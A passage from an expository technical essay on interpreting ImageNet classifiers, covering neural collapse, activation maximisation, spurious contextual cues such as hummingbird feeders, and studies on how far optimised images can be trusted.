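- The weight vector of each class becomes proportional to its centred class mean.
- The network comes to choose the class whose mean is nearest to the image's penultimate values.

At full collapse, w_k = α(μ_k − μ_G) for some constant α, where μ_k is the mean of class k and μ_G is the mean over all images. The class mean serves as a template, and maximising the logit moves the image towards it and away from the average image. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) adds that the constants in the logits offset the global mean, so the logit becomes w_k·(φ − μ_G).

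The template then matches the average boundary direction, because the centred means sum to zero. It differs from the boundary direction for a single rival class unless there are only two classes. With 1,000 classes, any two weight vectors are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of −1/999, and the angle between w_i and w_i − w_j is about 45 degrees.

Even a perfect template would not support the assembly reading either, because a template contains whatever is more common in photographs of the class than in the average photograph. If huskies often appear in snow, snow can be part of the template.

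It is doubtful how much of this applies to the ImageNet networks in this literature. Papyan and colleagues used 600 training images per class, without random crops, flips or any other data augmentation. Their plots also show movement towards collapse on ImageNet. But Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization*, point out that in the hardest ImageNet case in those plots, the variation within classes still exceeded the variation between them on the scale used there. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, the ratio of within-class to between-class variation was about 0.0001.

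Zhu and colleagues also give a simpler measure, the spread of a class's penultimate values divided by the length of their mean. It is 0.00075 in their own MNIST network and about 0.33 on ImageNet, a figure they take from a 2024 study by Cui and colleagues. The ImageNet figure probably understates the spread relative to the distance between classes, because the class means are not centred and may share a large common part. The class weights had nearly equal lengths, as collapse requires, but not equal angles. Early stopping and data augmentation, both common in practice, work against collapse.

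Related classes also stay closer together than collapse allows. Malashin and colleagues compared distances between ImageNet classes in the penultimate layer with those in WordNet, the database of word relations that ImageNet takes its classes from. The correlation reached 0.6 midway through training and then began to fall. At full collapse, all classes would be equally far apart, and the husky's weight vector would be no closer to the wolf's than to a fire engine's. Both dog-like classes could still have a large weight on a head unit, as in the constructed example, but their other weights would have to differ enough to cancel the overlap.

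The alignment between weights and class means may appear before the rest of neural collapse. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse* (2023) reports that in an ordinary ResNet-18, centred penultimate values cluster near the weight vector of the predicted class from early in training. That network was trained on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, so the result is weak evidence about ImageNet. One could check ResNet-50 directly by averaging the penultimate values of each class, subtracting the global mean and computing the cosine with the class's weights.

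If the variation within classes remains large, a template and a useful set of weights can differ greatly. Papyan and colleagues restate a 1990 result by Webb and Lowe for fixed features and a squared-error loss. When the features are uncorrelated, each weight is proportional to its feature's centred class mean divided by that feature's variance. Suppose the head has a centred mean of 1 and a variance of 4, and the collar has a centred mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. The template is then mostly head, while the weights, in the ratio 0.25 to 2, are mostly collar. The networks in this literature are trained with a different loss and also learn their features, so the formula only illustrates how the template and weights can differ.

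### From a whole object in the image to a whole object in the unit

If the optimised image shows a whole object, it is natural to conclude that the unit represents a whole object. The conclusion depends on several premises:

- The unit caused the object's completeness, rather than the prior or the starting image.
- Each main part of the object raises the unit's activation.
- The unit responds more to the parts together than to the sum of the parts alone.
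- What holds at the maximum also holds for ordinary photographs.
- The unit itself combines the parts.

A complete object in a visualisation may come from the method used to make the image rather than from the unit. A learned generator can supply a missing stalk, and an average photograph can supply a table under a milk can. The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues with cut-up photographs gives some reassurance, since their generator also produced cut-up objects for the classes that contained them. It also shows that a network of this type can use the arrangement of parts, because its labels required it to tell intact photographs from rearranged ones. Ordinary ImageNet labels may not require a network to use arrangement.

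The easiest premise to test is that each part raises the activation, since removing a part from the finished image should then lower it.

A complete object in the image is weak evidence that the unit needs the parts together. The husky logit is a plain sum, yet its best image contains both a head and a collar, because each adds to the score and the best image under the length limit mixes them in proportion to their weights. Similarly, a unit that simply adds up an object's ten distinctive parts could produce an image in which the object looks complete. A correct arrangement of the parts is better evidence, but it could also come from the prior. The test of showing the parts alone and together applies here too, with an additional image that has them in the wrong places.

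Inferences from the maximum to ordinary photographs are also unreliable. The head supplies 80 per cent of the husky logit at the maximum, but none of the difference between the husky and wolf logits. The image would therefore show fairly well what separates huskies from lorries, but poorly what separates them from wolves, which the network is more likely to confuse with huskies.

Srinivas and Fleuret suggest why class images might resemble typical objects even if the classifier's decisions depend on less than the whole object. A classifier's logits can be treated as the logarithms of unnormalised image probabilities, so a higher husky logit means that an image is more probable among huskies. Maximising the logit then finds the most probable husky under this implicit model. They conjecture that ordinary training happens to bring the implicit model close to the real distribution of photographs.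 In their experiments on small images, strengthening this match made the logits' gradients more structured, and weakening it made them less so. If they are right, a recognisable husky shows that the implicit model is good but reveals little about how the network separates classes.

The premise that the unit itself combines the parts is false for class units, which only add their inputs. At most, the path from the pixels to the class unit detects a whole object, and the assembly happens in the layers below the unit. Most people may mean only this when they say that a class unit detects huskies. The distinction matters when someone wants to find the assembly in the network or remove it.

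Inferring a boundary unit from a scattered image is no more reliable than the opposite inference, because a weak prior or pooling can produce fragments even when channels in the last block respond to assembled heads.

### Penultimate units

A penultimate unit contributes to all 1,000 class logits, so it has no single decision boundary. A change of δ in unit m shifts the difference between the logits for classes i and j by δ(w_im − w_jm). There are 499,500 pairs of classes, and the unit can affect the decision for any pair for which its weights differ. In the husky example, the head unit has a large effect on the choice between husky and lorry but none on the choice between husky and wolf.

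For these units, the boundary reading therefore has to be about groups of classes. Because the class weights are nearly centred, a penultimate unit's weights sum to about zero over all classes, so the unit raises the scores of some classes relative to the average and lowers others. The boundary reading holds if the unit responds to whatever separates those two groups, including typical surroundings. Under the assembly reading, the unit should respond to one object or part, and respond more weakly when pieces of it are missing or in the wrong places.

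Penultimate units suit activation maximisation better than class units in one respect. Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes all the logit images but leaves φ, and so every penultimate unit's image, unchanged. Penultimate units can also compute more than a weighted sum. An fc7 unit has its own rectifier, so a negative bias can make it respond only when several fc6 units are active together. In ResNet-50, the channel behind a penultimate unit can require several parts in a certain arrangement.

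However, neural collapse gives no reason to expect a single penultimate unit to have a clear meaning. It fixes the angles between the class means but allows them to rotate together. A unit might respond to all dogs in one rotation and to huskies, teapots and bridges in another, while the network's output probabilities stay the same. Rectifiers rule out rotations that would make any value negative, but many others may remain. A mixed image from a penultimate unit may therefore reflect only the direction in which training happened to leave that unit, rather than an assembled object or a useful contrast between two groups of classes.

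## What class and penultimate images show about the evidence used

In the husky example, a collar alone gave a higher husky probability than an image that was mostly head. Real networks had produced similar results by 2015, when Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune published their fooling images. An ImageNet network assigned these images to classes with high confidence, although people could not recognise anything in them. This suggested that the network had learned a few cues that distinguish each class, but little about what members of the class look like.

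A year later, Nguyen and the same two colleagues drew a different conclusion from their images of separate facets. They saw more coherent structure and more context in these images than in those from earlier methods, and took this as support for the view that a classifier learns more than a sparse set of discriminative features. On this view, it also learns what typical examples of a class look like as a whole, somewhat as a generative model does.

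The two findings are compatible. A fooling image shows that a few cues are enough for a high class probability, but the network may have learned much more about the class. The 2016 images show that further cues also raise the class logit, at least where the structure did not come from the average photograph used to start the run.

The context in these images fits the boundary reading at least as well as the assembly reading. For example, one facet of the pool table unit is a close-up of balls on green felt. The balls are not part of the table, but few other ImageNet classes contain them.

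### Dumbbells with arms, and groceries without a shop

Also in 2015, Google engineers published images optimised for the class "dumbbell", in which the dumbbells had arms attached. Under the assembly reading, the network may have learned the scene of an arm lifting a weight. Under the boundary reading, the arm adds to the logit because arms are more common in photographs of dumbbells than in photographs of most other things. Both readings could produce the same optimised image.

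Photographs of arms without dumbbells would help to show whether arms are enough for a network to classify an image as a dumbbell. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, came close to this test by collecting 75 photographs without dumbbells that at least two of four networks classified as dumbbells. Something other than a dumbbell can therefore be enough, but this does not establish that arms are.

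The grocery store images described earlier fit neither reading well, because CaffeNet ranked "custard apple" or "fig" above "grocery store" for two of them. If the unit required a shop scene, rows of fruit should not activate it strongly. The boundary reading predicts images without cues for rival classes, but these images consist almost entirely of such cues.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the network may learn to give both the shop and the fruit a high probability because the training labels group such produce with shopfronts. This is a good strategy under the usual top-5 measure, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five most probable. They also expected that a run without regularisation would have put "grocery store" first.

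A class logit measures roughly how far the class leads the average class, so a single rival can score higher without lowering the logit much. Maximising the probability instead would have pushed the fig score down. The fruit is therefore weak evidence against the boundary reading, and mainly shows that produce without a shop raises the grocery store logit.

### Splitting a class logit into components

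These early cases are a handful of images, most of them with several cues at once. To study the cues separately, Neuhaus and colleagues split each class logit into parts and made an optimised image for each part. They call the method class-wise neural PCA. It starts by multiplying every penultimate value by its weight for class k:

ψ(x) = w_k ⊙ φ(x)

The entries of ψ(x) add up to the class logit, apart from the constant b_k. Next, the method computes ψ for every training photograph of the class, subtracts the mean ψ̄, and finds the principal components v₁, v₂ and so on. These are perpendicular directions of length 1, in order of how much the photographs vary along them. The contribution of component l to the logit of an image is

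α_l(x) = s_l · [v_l·(ψ(x) − ψ̄)]

where s_l is the sum of the entries of v_l. The part in square brackets measures how far the image lies from the class mean along this direction, and s_l converts that distance into an effect on the logit. The whole logit is then

f_k(x) = Σ_l α_l(x) + Σⱼ ψ̄ⱼ + b_k

The last two terms are the same for every image.

An example shows what the components represent. Suppose the class "hummingbird" uses two penultimate units, one for the bird with a weight of 2 and one for a bird feeder with a weight of 1, and b_k is zero. Each unit is 1 if its object is present and 0 if not. Every training photograph contains a bird, and 15 per cent also contain a feeder. The mean of ψ is therefore (2, 0.15), so the constant part of the logit is 2.15.

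| Image | Feeder component | Bird component | Logit | Logit without the feeder's positive contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird and feeder | 0.85 | 0 | 3 | 2.15 |
| Bird alone | −0.15 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Feeder alone | 0.85 | −2 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Neither | −0.15 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The feeder is the first component because it is the only thing that varies between the photographs. The bird contributes more to the logit, but it is in every photograph, so its contribution is part of the constant. In real photographs, birds vary in pose and size, so some components will reflect them. Even so, the method is better at finding what differs between photographs of a class than what they share. We cannot tell from the number of components how much of a logit comes from the object and how much from the surroundings.

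### Optimised images for single components

To visualise a component, Neuhaus and colleagues start from a uniform grey image g and search for the change δ that maximises α_l(g + δ). The search takes 200 steps, and the length of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared values) may not exceed 30. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, the usual size for a ResNet-50, this allows an average change of about 0.08 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, or larger changes in a smaller area. They kept the limit small because pushing an activation too high produces exaggerated images. The grey image contains no trace of a feeder or a bird, so starting from it also avoids a weakness of the 2016 method.

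With an ordinary network, this search would produce meaningless noise. The method therefore uses a ResNet-50 trained adversarially, which means that a program slightly alters each training image to provoke an error and the network learns to classify the altered version correctly. In such a network, small changes that raise a class score tend to be visible and meaningful. The training thus acts as a prior, without an image generator that could add a missing bird. The robust network is less accurate, however. It classified 57.4 per cent of ImageNet's test photographs correctly, against 81.2 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50 in the same comparison. Findings about the cues it uses need to be checked on ordinary networks.

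The penultimate layer has 2,048 units, so each class has 2,048 components. Neuhaus and colleagues made images for the 128 with the largest variance and kept the ten whose images the network assigned to the class with the highest confidence. For each of these, a machine learning researcher looked at the optimised image, the five training photographs with the highest contributions, and heat maps of the regions responsible. The researcher marked a component as spurious if all of the following held:

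- The optimised image showed mainly something that does not belong to the class.
- All five photographs also contained it.
- The heat maps were mostly off the class object.

This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes, and produced 337 spurious components. A second person checked them and removed 15, which left 322 components in 233 classes.

That is about 3 per cent of the 10,000 components inspected. It is probably an undercount of the network's contextual cues, because the strict criteria excluded any component whose image showed the object and its surroundings together.

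For the hummingbird class, the second component's image showed a bird feeder and no bird. A feeder was visible in 15 per cent of the training photographs, and part of one was visible in another 15 per cent, which belong to the third component. An image of the typical hummingbird photograph would not include a feeder. The second component's image instead fits the boundary reading, because feeders of this kind appear only with hummingbirds in the training set, which makes a feeder excellent evidence for the class when one is present.

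### Photographs of the feeder without the bird

Because an optimised image of a feeder is artificial, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that contained the context but not the class object. They sorted the nine million photographs in OpenImages by a component's contribution and examined the top 625 that the robust network assigned to the class. They kept a photograph if it did not show the object and if three ordinary networks, a ResNeXt-101, an EfficientNet-B5 and a ConvNeXt-B, also assigned it to the class. For the classes with reported counts, this left between 77 photographs (hummingbird) and 179 (freight car, where the context was graffiti).

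Many of the hummingbird photographs showed red flowers. Parts of hummingbird feeders imitate flowers, so the component may respond to something the two have in common. OpenImages contains few of these feeders, so Neuhaus and colleagues added feeder photographs from Flickr and filtered them in the same way. Some of these show bees on the feeder, and all four networks classified them as "hummingbird" even though ImageNet has a bee class.

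This is strong evidence that the context can be enough, in ordinary networks as well as the robust one. It gives no rate, because the selection required all four networks to agree. For a fairer measure, Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten photographs for each of three classes without using any network to choose them. They then tested the robust network before and after removing the positive contributions of the spurious components:

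f′_k(x) = f_k(x) − Σ_l max(α_l(x), 0)

| Class and context | Photographs assigned to the class | After removal | Mean class probability | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird: feeder | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Gondola: buildings and canal | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| Flagpole: US flag | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The samples are small, so six out of ten is compatible with a true rate between about 26 and 88 per cent. The check also did not include the ordinary networks. But it does show that the effect isn't confined to photographs a network had already selected.

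Subtracting part of a logit is bound to lower it, so comparing the effects on two sets of photographs is more informative. Removing the contributions cut the number of wrong labels on these 30 photographs from 21 to 7, but lowered accuracy on ImageNet's test photographs only from 57.4 to 56.8 per cent. If the whole fall occurred in the 233 affected classes, accuracy there would have dropped by about 2.6 percentage points, although gains in some classes could hide larger losses in others. Most correct answers evidently did not depend on the removed contributions.

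These results show that the hummingbird class unit can respond strongly without a whole hummingbird, but the network could still represent one. In the constructed example, the bird unit could require a beak, wings and body in the right places, and a feeder would still add 1 to the logit. The feeder unit could also require the parts of a feeder to be in the right places. One could test whether the arrangement of parts matters by cutting up the feeder photographs and rearranging the pieces, with the controls described in the previous section.

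### The effect of the competing classes

For a larger comparison, Neuhaus and colleagues built Spurious ImageNet, a dataset of 100 classes with 75 photographs for each that show the context without the object. A photograph qualified only if at least two of the four networks assigned it to the class and two people agreed that the object was absent. A network's score is the probability that it gives a random test photograph of the class a higher class probability than a random photograph of the context alone. A perfect score is 1, and chance is 0.5.

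The robust network, which supplied the optimised images, averaged 0.630 and an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 0.851, so the robust network depends more on these cues. Part of the difference may arise because the robust network helped to choose the photographs and the ordinary ResNet-50 did not. For bookshops, the robust network scored only 0.332, which means that it usually gave shopfronts without a bookshop a higher bookshop probability than it gave real bookshops. Removing the spurious components raised this score to 0.932.

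Neuhaus and colleagues also transferred the removal to other networks. In each network's weighted penultimate values, they found the direction that varied most closely with the original component and removed it. In the ordinary ResNet-50, the average rose only from 0.851 to 0.860. The rise may have been small because this network spreads the same context over several directions and the procedure finds only one of them.

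A classifier can score well on average and still mislabel many images. A ConvNeXt-L scored 0.93 for the class "quill" but assigned more than 70 per cent of the photographs of handwriting without a quill to that class. All 75 photographs for the class "puck" received that label, although none contains a puck. The puck is tiny or invisible in ice hockey photographs, and Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned it. Their photographs show only that the players and the rink are enough to produce the label. To show that the puck itself contributes nothing, they would need a photograph of a puck on a plain table.

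If the boundary reading is right, a cue should also lose weight when it gains a class of its own. The larger ImageNet-21k dataset has classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, which are cues for flagpoles, hummingbirds and koalas. A vision transformer trained on the usual 1,000 classes scored 0.850 on Spurious ImageNet. The same design trained on ImageNet-21k scored 0.931, and further training on the 1,000 classes lowered its score to 0.917.

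The rise from 0.850 could reflect more training data. The later fall is better evidence, because the earlier training was the same and the competing classes changed. Most of the networks that Neuhaus and colleagues tested before and after the further training showed such a fall, but two Swin transformers rose, one from 0.808 to 0.877 and the other from 0.820 to 0.898. The comparison does not isolate the choice of classes, as retraining only the output layer would, because the further training also changed the layers below it.

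### Labelling single penultimate units

Neural PCA analyses the input to a class unit, and each component usually combines many penultimate units. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) examined single penultimate units, also in a robust ResNet-50. They measured a unit's importance for a class by multiplying its weight for that class by its mean activation over the training photographs that the network assigned to the class. They took the five most important units for each of 232 classes.

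For each pair of class and unit, workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw the five photographs from the class that activated the unit most strongly. They also saw heat maps and versions of the photographs that a program had changed to activate the unit more strongly. One heat map covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered photograph showed that the unit responded to the wires. The workers decided whether each unit responded to the main object ("core") or to other objects or the background ("spurious"). By majority vote of five workers, 160 of the 1,160 pairs were spurious, spread over 93 classes and including all five pairs for each of "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt".

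Singla and Feizi added noise to these regions to test whether networks depend on them. For the class "drake", an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4 per cent of clean photographs correctly. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Drakes are an extreme case, because averaged over all classes, noise on core and spurious regions reduced accuracy by similar amounts in four ordinary networks.

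The noise test measures whether a network still recognises an object when its surroundings are damaged, whereas the feeder photographs show what happens when the object is absent. The network often failed to recognise drakes even when the bird was almost intact. But the masks that direct the noise are soft and inexact, so some of it can reach the bird. This matters most at high noise levels, such as the level at which the network recognised almost no ostriches when noise was added to their surroundings.

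Neuhaus and colleagues criticise selecting single units by their highest mean contributions. In the constructed example, the bird's mean contribution is 2 and the feeder's is 0.15, so a feeder unit would rank low even if it were decisive in the photographs that contained a feeder. When they applied neural PCA to Singla and Feizi's network, they found the feeder, which the top five hummingbird units had not revealed.

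Neuhaus and colleagues also found that the top units often duplicate one another. For "badger", three of the five units had exactly the same five top photographs. For "groom", four units had very similar photographs, but workers labelled three of the units spurious and one core. They add that altering a photograph that already shows a feature may only intensify it, while a grey image doesn't contain the feature to begin with.

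These are good reasons to prefer neural PCA for finding contexts that a class unit uses. They are less relevant to what a penultimate unit detects, because each component is specific to one class and changes with that class's training photographs. A penultimate unit's role can also differ between classes. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) extended the labelling to all 1,000 classes and found 630 spurious pairs in 357 classes. One unit that responds to flowers is core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly".

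The flower unit's double label may be correct, although Neuhaus and colleagues count such labels as a weakness of the approach. The unit may detect assembled flowers, and both class units may use it as evidence, one for the flower itself and the other for what the butterfly sits on. In that case, the assembly reading is right about the penultimate unit, and the boundary reading about the butterfly's class unit.

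Wang and colleagues then ranked the photographs of each class by how strongly they activated its spurious units. All 89 networks they compared were less accurate overall on photographs with little of the usual context, such as otters on land. In some classes, however, accuracy was lower when the context was present, because the context was more typical of another class. The boundary reading predicts such cases. But many of the misclassified photographs in these classes were mislabelled or contained several objects, so some apparent errors may have been reasonable answers.

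### Changing the surroundings and keeping the object

Sorting photographs cannot hold the object constant, since otters on land may also differ from swimming otters in pose and size. *DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) uses an image generator to change an object's surroundings in a single photograph. The method first finds the starting noise and text description from which Stable Diffusion reproduces the photograph, then adjusts them to raise or lower the activation of a chosen penultimate unit while penalising changes to the object. The network under study needs no adversarial training, because the generator keeps the images natural.

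They applied this to units that Singla and Feizi had labelled spurious. Raising one unit for the class "fiddler crab" added sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand. The crab hardly changed, but the network's confidence in the class changed greatly. A unit for "prairie chicken" had the same effect with dry grass. Optimising the photograph directly, as in *Salient ImageNet*, activated the units more strongly but produced artificial patterns and mostly reduced confidence in the class. Maximising a cue can therefore obscure its effect in ordinary photographs.

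Augustin and colleagues take these results as a strong sign that sand and dry grass alone would trigger the classes. But every image in the crab series contains a crab, so the series shows only that sand adds to the evidence from the crab. Photographs of empty beaches would test whether sand alone is enough.

In another experiment, closer to that test, they started from photographs of a fireboat and an alligator and raised the first neural PCA component of the class "great white shark". The surface of the water changed and the network predicted "great white shark", although the boat and the alligator were still visible and no part of a shark had appeared. These examples show that water can outweigh a visible object. They are few, however, and the program chose the new water because it raised the component, so they do not show how often ordinary sea photographs have this effect.

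The same method also suggests that human labels for penultimate units can be too broad. In an ordinary ImageNet network, Augustin and colleagues made images for four units that all seemed to respond to water. Each unit responded strongly to its own kind of water and not to the images for the other three. Pictures generated from the word "water" activated two of these units only weakly. It remains unclear whether such a unit detects a texture or a whole scene, because the generator produces a coherent scene in either case.

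### Images for the most influential units

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, a more recent paper, compares convolutional networks with transformers. Its method takes a photograph, finds the six penultimate units that contributed most to the network's prediction, and optimises an image to maximise the sum of their activations. In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 assigned 92 per cent of the resulting images to the class it had predicted for the photograph. On average, its confidence was 1.19 times as high as for the original photograph.

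Some agreement is expected because the procedure selects units that raise the class logit and then activates them. Still, the preferred content of only six of the 2,048 units was usually enough to give the class a higher logit than any of the other 999. This result does not distinguish between the readings, because the six units could respond to whole objects, parts or surroundings. Labelling the units as core or spurious, as Singla and Feizi did, would show how often the network predicts the class from an image that lacks the object.

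The same procedure failed on a vision transformer, which assigned only 11 per cent of the images to the predicted class. The paper attributes this to features being more entangled in transformers. If each unit responds to several things, an image can activate the six units through content unrelated to the class. The figure rose to 99 per cent with a sparse autoencoder, an added network that re-expresses the penultimate values as a small number of active features. Images for single penultimate units in the transformer were therefore a poor guide to the evidence behind a prediction, even though that evidence could be recovered from the layer as a whole.

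## How far optimised images can be trusted

A network may assign an optimised image to the expected class but rely on different channels from those it uses for photographs. For example, an image optimised for a cat unit could raise the logit through channels that photographs of cats hardly activate, which would make it a poor guide to how the network recognises real cats.

### Activations compared layer by layer

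Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, tested whether InceptionV1 processes optimised images differently from photographs. They used class units because it is known what these should respond to, such as cats for a cat unit. For each of ten randomly chosen classes, they made ten images with the method of *Feature Visualization*. They compared the activations these images produced with those produced by correctly classified photographs, in 138 layers and sublayers.

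Their measure was Spearman's correlation, which ranks all the activations in a layer from lowest to highest for each image and compares the two rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. To put all the layers on one scale, they computed

s = (r_opt − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

The score s = (r_opt − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff) measures how closely an optimised image resembles photographs of its class. Here r_opt is the average correlation between the optimised image and those photographs, r_same is the average correlation between two photographs of the same class, and r_diff is the average for two photographs of different classes. An optimised cat image scores 1 if it resembles photographs of cats as closely as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. If r_opt were 0.3, r_same 0.6 and r_diff 0.2,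 s would be 0.25.

The similarity measure s stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that optimised images do not explain how the network processes photographs. They recommend using the images to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis about it.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unusual picture would produce unusual activations, using two other sets of photographs: ImageNet-V2, a newer collection for the same classes, and NINCO, which contains no ImageNet classes. In both sets, activations for photographs of the same class were much more similar to one another than activations for optimised images were to those for ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. A moderate change in the type of image therefore does not explain the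 result, but the researchers acknowledge that optimised images may be much further from ImageNet than NINCO is.

Part of the gap may also come from features appearing at different positions in the two images. Each activation belongs to one channel at one position, and the correlation compares the images position by position. A photograph usually shows one cat near the centre, while an optimised image may have eyes and fur all over it. A channel for eyes could respond strongly to both images but at different positions, which would make the correlation low. Averaging each channel over all positions before computing the correlation would show how much of the gap is due to position.

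The low scores in the earliest layers matter less than those in the middle layers. Two photographs of cats need not share many edges or colours, so the two baselines may be close together in the early layers. Geirhos and colleagues left out a few layers where the baselines differed by less than 0.01. The middle layers respond to textures and parts of objects, which a good cat image should share with real cats.

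### What the rise in the last third means for late units

If the sublayers are spread evenly over InceptionV1's nine blocks, the last third begins at about mixed4e and covers the late units. The rise in similarity there is encouraging, but the procedure guarantees some of it. Maximising a class logit raises the penultimate values that have positive weights for the class, and training made photographs of the class raise many of the same values. Optimised images and photographs therefore have to produce more similar activations close to the output, whatever happens in earlier layers.

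A useful control would repeat the comparison with the noisy images produced by optimising without a prior. If their similarity to photographs rises just as much in the last third, we can't infer anything from the rise about the recognisable parts of the better images.

The rise supports a limited claim, that an image optimised for a class unit activates many of the late channels that photographs of the class activate. The image is therefore some evidence of which late features the class unit uses, but much weaker evidence of how the network builds those features, because that happens in the middle layers. In InceptionV1's dog-head pathways, for example, a complete dog's head in an optimised image might activate a late head channel through combinations of earlier channels that a real dog would not produce. Geirhos and colleagues similarly warn that a higher correlation in later layers does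 not mean that the activations arose along the same paths.

Results from Görgün and colleagues also cast doubt on whether the rise would be as large in ResNet-50. They made images for five dog breeds with the Fourier method and plotted the images' penultimate-layer values on a t-SNE map alongside those of real photographs. The photographs formed five clusters, but the optimised images of all five breeds fell on a single point away from every cluster. Distances on a t-SNE map are unreliable, but this overlap suggests that the optimised images have more in common with one another than with the dogs they should show.

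A high score would not be enough to make an image trustworthy either. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to grass, in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic image of a cow on grass would score highly, although the unit does not respond to the cow.

### What a maximum can reveal about a function

An optimised image shows only where a unit's activation is highest, even if the network processes the image exactly like a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues asked what we can infer from such an image about the unit's response to other images.

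The theorem assumes that the viewer has more information than usual: the images that produce a unit's highest and lowest possible activations, and both values. The viewer could predict the unit's activation for any image by guessing the value halfway between these extremes, which is never wrong by more than half the range. No prediction rule is guaranteed to do better. For any unit and any rule, there is a unit with the same extreme images and values for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input.

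Suppose an image has a husky-like head to degree h and snow to degree s, both between 0 and 1. Unit A computes 0.9h + 0.1(1 − s), and unit B computes 0.1h + 0.9(1 − s).

| Image | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Head, no snow | 1 | 1 |
| Snow, no head | 0 | 0 |
| Head and snow | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Both units have the same optimised image, a head without snow, and the same image of lowest activation. But unit A detects heads, while unit B mainly responds to the absence of snow, which may be a cue for a rival class. These two images cannot distinguish the units, but a single photograph of a husky in the snow would, because it contains both a head and snow.

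The proof uses an even simpler pair of functions, whose one input is the share of an object's parts that are visible. One function stays at 0 until half the parts are visible, then rises steadily to 1. The other rises from 0 to 1 over the first half and stays there. Both are lowest when no parts are visible and highest when all are. With exactly half the parts visible, the first gives 0 and the second gives 1, so any prediction is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. (The second function reaches its maximum halfway, but a slight upward slope after that point would make the complete object the only maximum and change little else.) An optimised image showing a whole object is therefore compatible with a unit that needs most of the object and with one that needs only half.

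Knowing more about the type of function helps surprisingly little:

| What the viewer knows about the unit | Can the viewer predict its value for a new image, exactly or approximately? | Can the viewer tell whether the value is closer to the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network that fits its training data as well as possible | No | No |
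| Its value changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as the inputs increase | No | No |
| It is convex (it curves upwards everywhere) | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with several inputs | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

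For convex functions, the worst-case error falls from half the activation's range to a quarter. A limit on the activation's rate of change doesn't help if it lets the activation cover its whole range within half the distance between the two extreme images.

The entry for linear functions with several inputs depends on how the search limits the image. Units A and B are both linear plus a constant, and they share a maximum because h and s cannot exceed 1. Geirhos and colleagues note that regularisation could make such functions easier to predict. The earlier husky example instead limited the total length of the list of penultimate values, so the best list was proportional to the husky weights and revealed their relative sizes. It would not reveal a negative weight, because rectified values cannot fall below zero. A weight of 0 on snow and a weight of −3 would both produce an image without snow.

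### Worst cases and ordinary networks

The theorem guarantees that each unit has a misleading counterpart, but not that training ever produces one. Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often it does, though they point out that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn. They also say that a viewer who does better than chance on one function must do worse on its counterpart. But this matters in practice only if the counterparts are about equally common. If trained networks contain many units like A and few like B, someone who always assumes a unit is a head detector will usually be right.

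The theorem covers the largest error over all possible images, most of which are noise, so a unit could be unpredictable for noise and still respond to photographs as its optimised image suggests. Geirhos and colleagues say they could prove similar results for average error, with constants that depend on the number of inputs, but most of the images in that average would still be noise.

Dataset examples provide some of the missing information. If they are only the highest-scoring photographs, they have the same weakness as optimised images, because two functions can share their top five or ten images and still differ greatly on others. A random sample of photographs from across the unit's range is much more informative, since each one adds a measured activation away from the maximum. The sample can show how the unit usually responds to images of the kind it contains, though not how it responds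 to every possible image. To tell units A and B apart, it would only need to include some huskies in snow.

Someone who can modify a network can deliberately make its optimised images misleading. Geirhos and colleagues modified InceptionV1 so that optimising for its class units produced arbitrary new images, while its accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

### Whether people can predict a unit's response

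Optimised images are useful only if people can interpret them. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this for channels of InceptionV1. On each trial, a participant saw two photographs, one from the top of a channel's activation range and one from the bottom, and had to say which activated the channel strongly. In the main condition, the participant also saw nine images with very high activation and nine with very low activation as a guide. These were either optimised images or other photographs.

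In the first experiment, ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 channels from mixed3a to mixed5b. They chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials with optimised images and in 92 per cent with photographs. Without any guide, they scored close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

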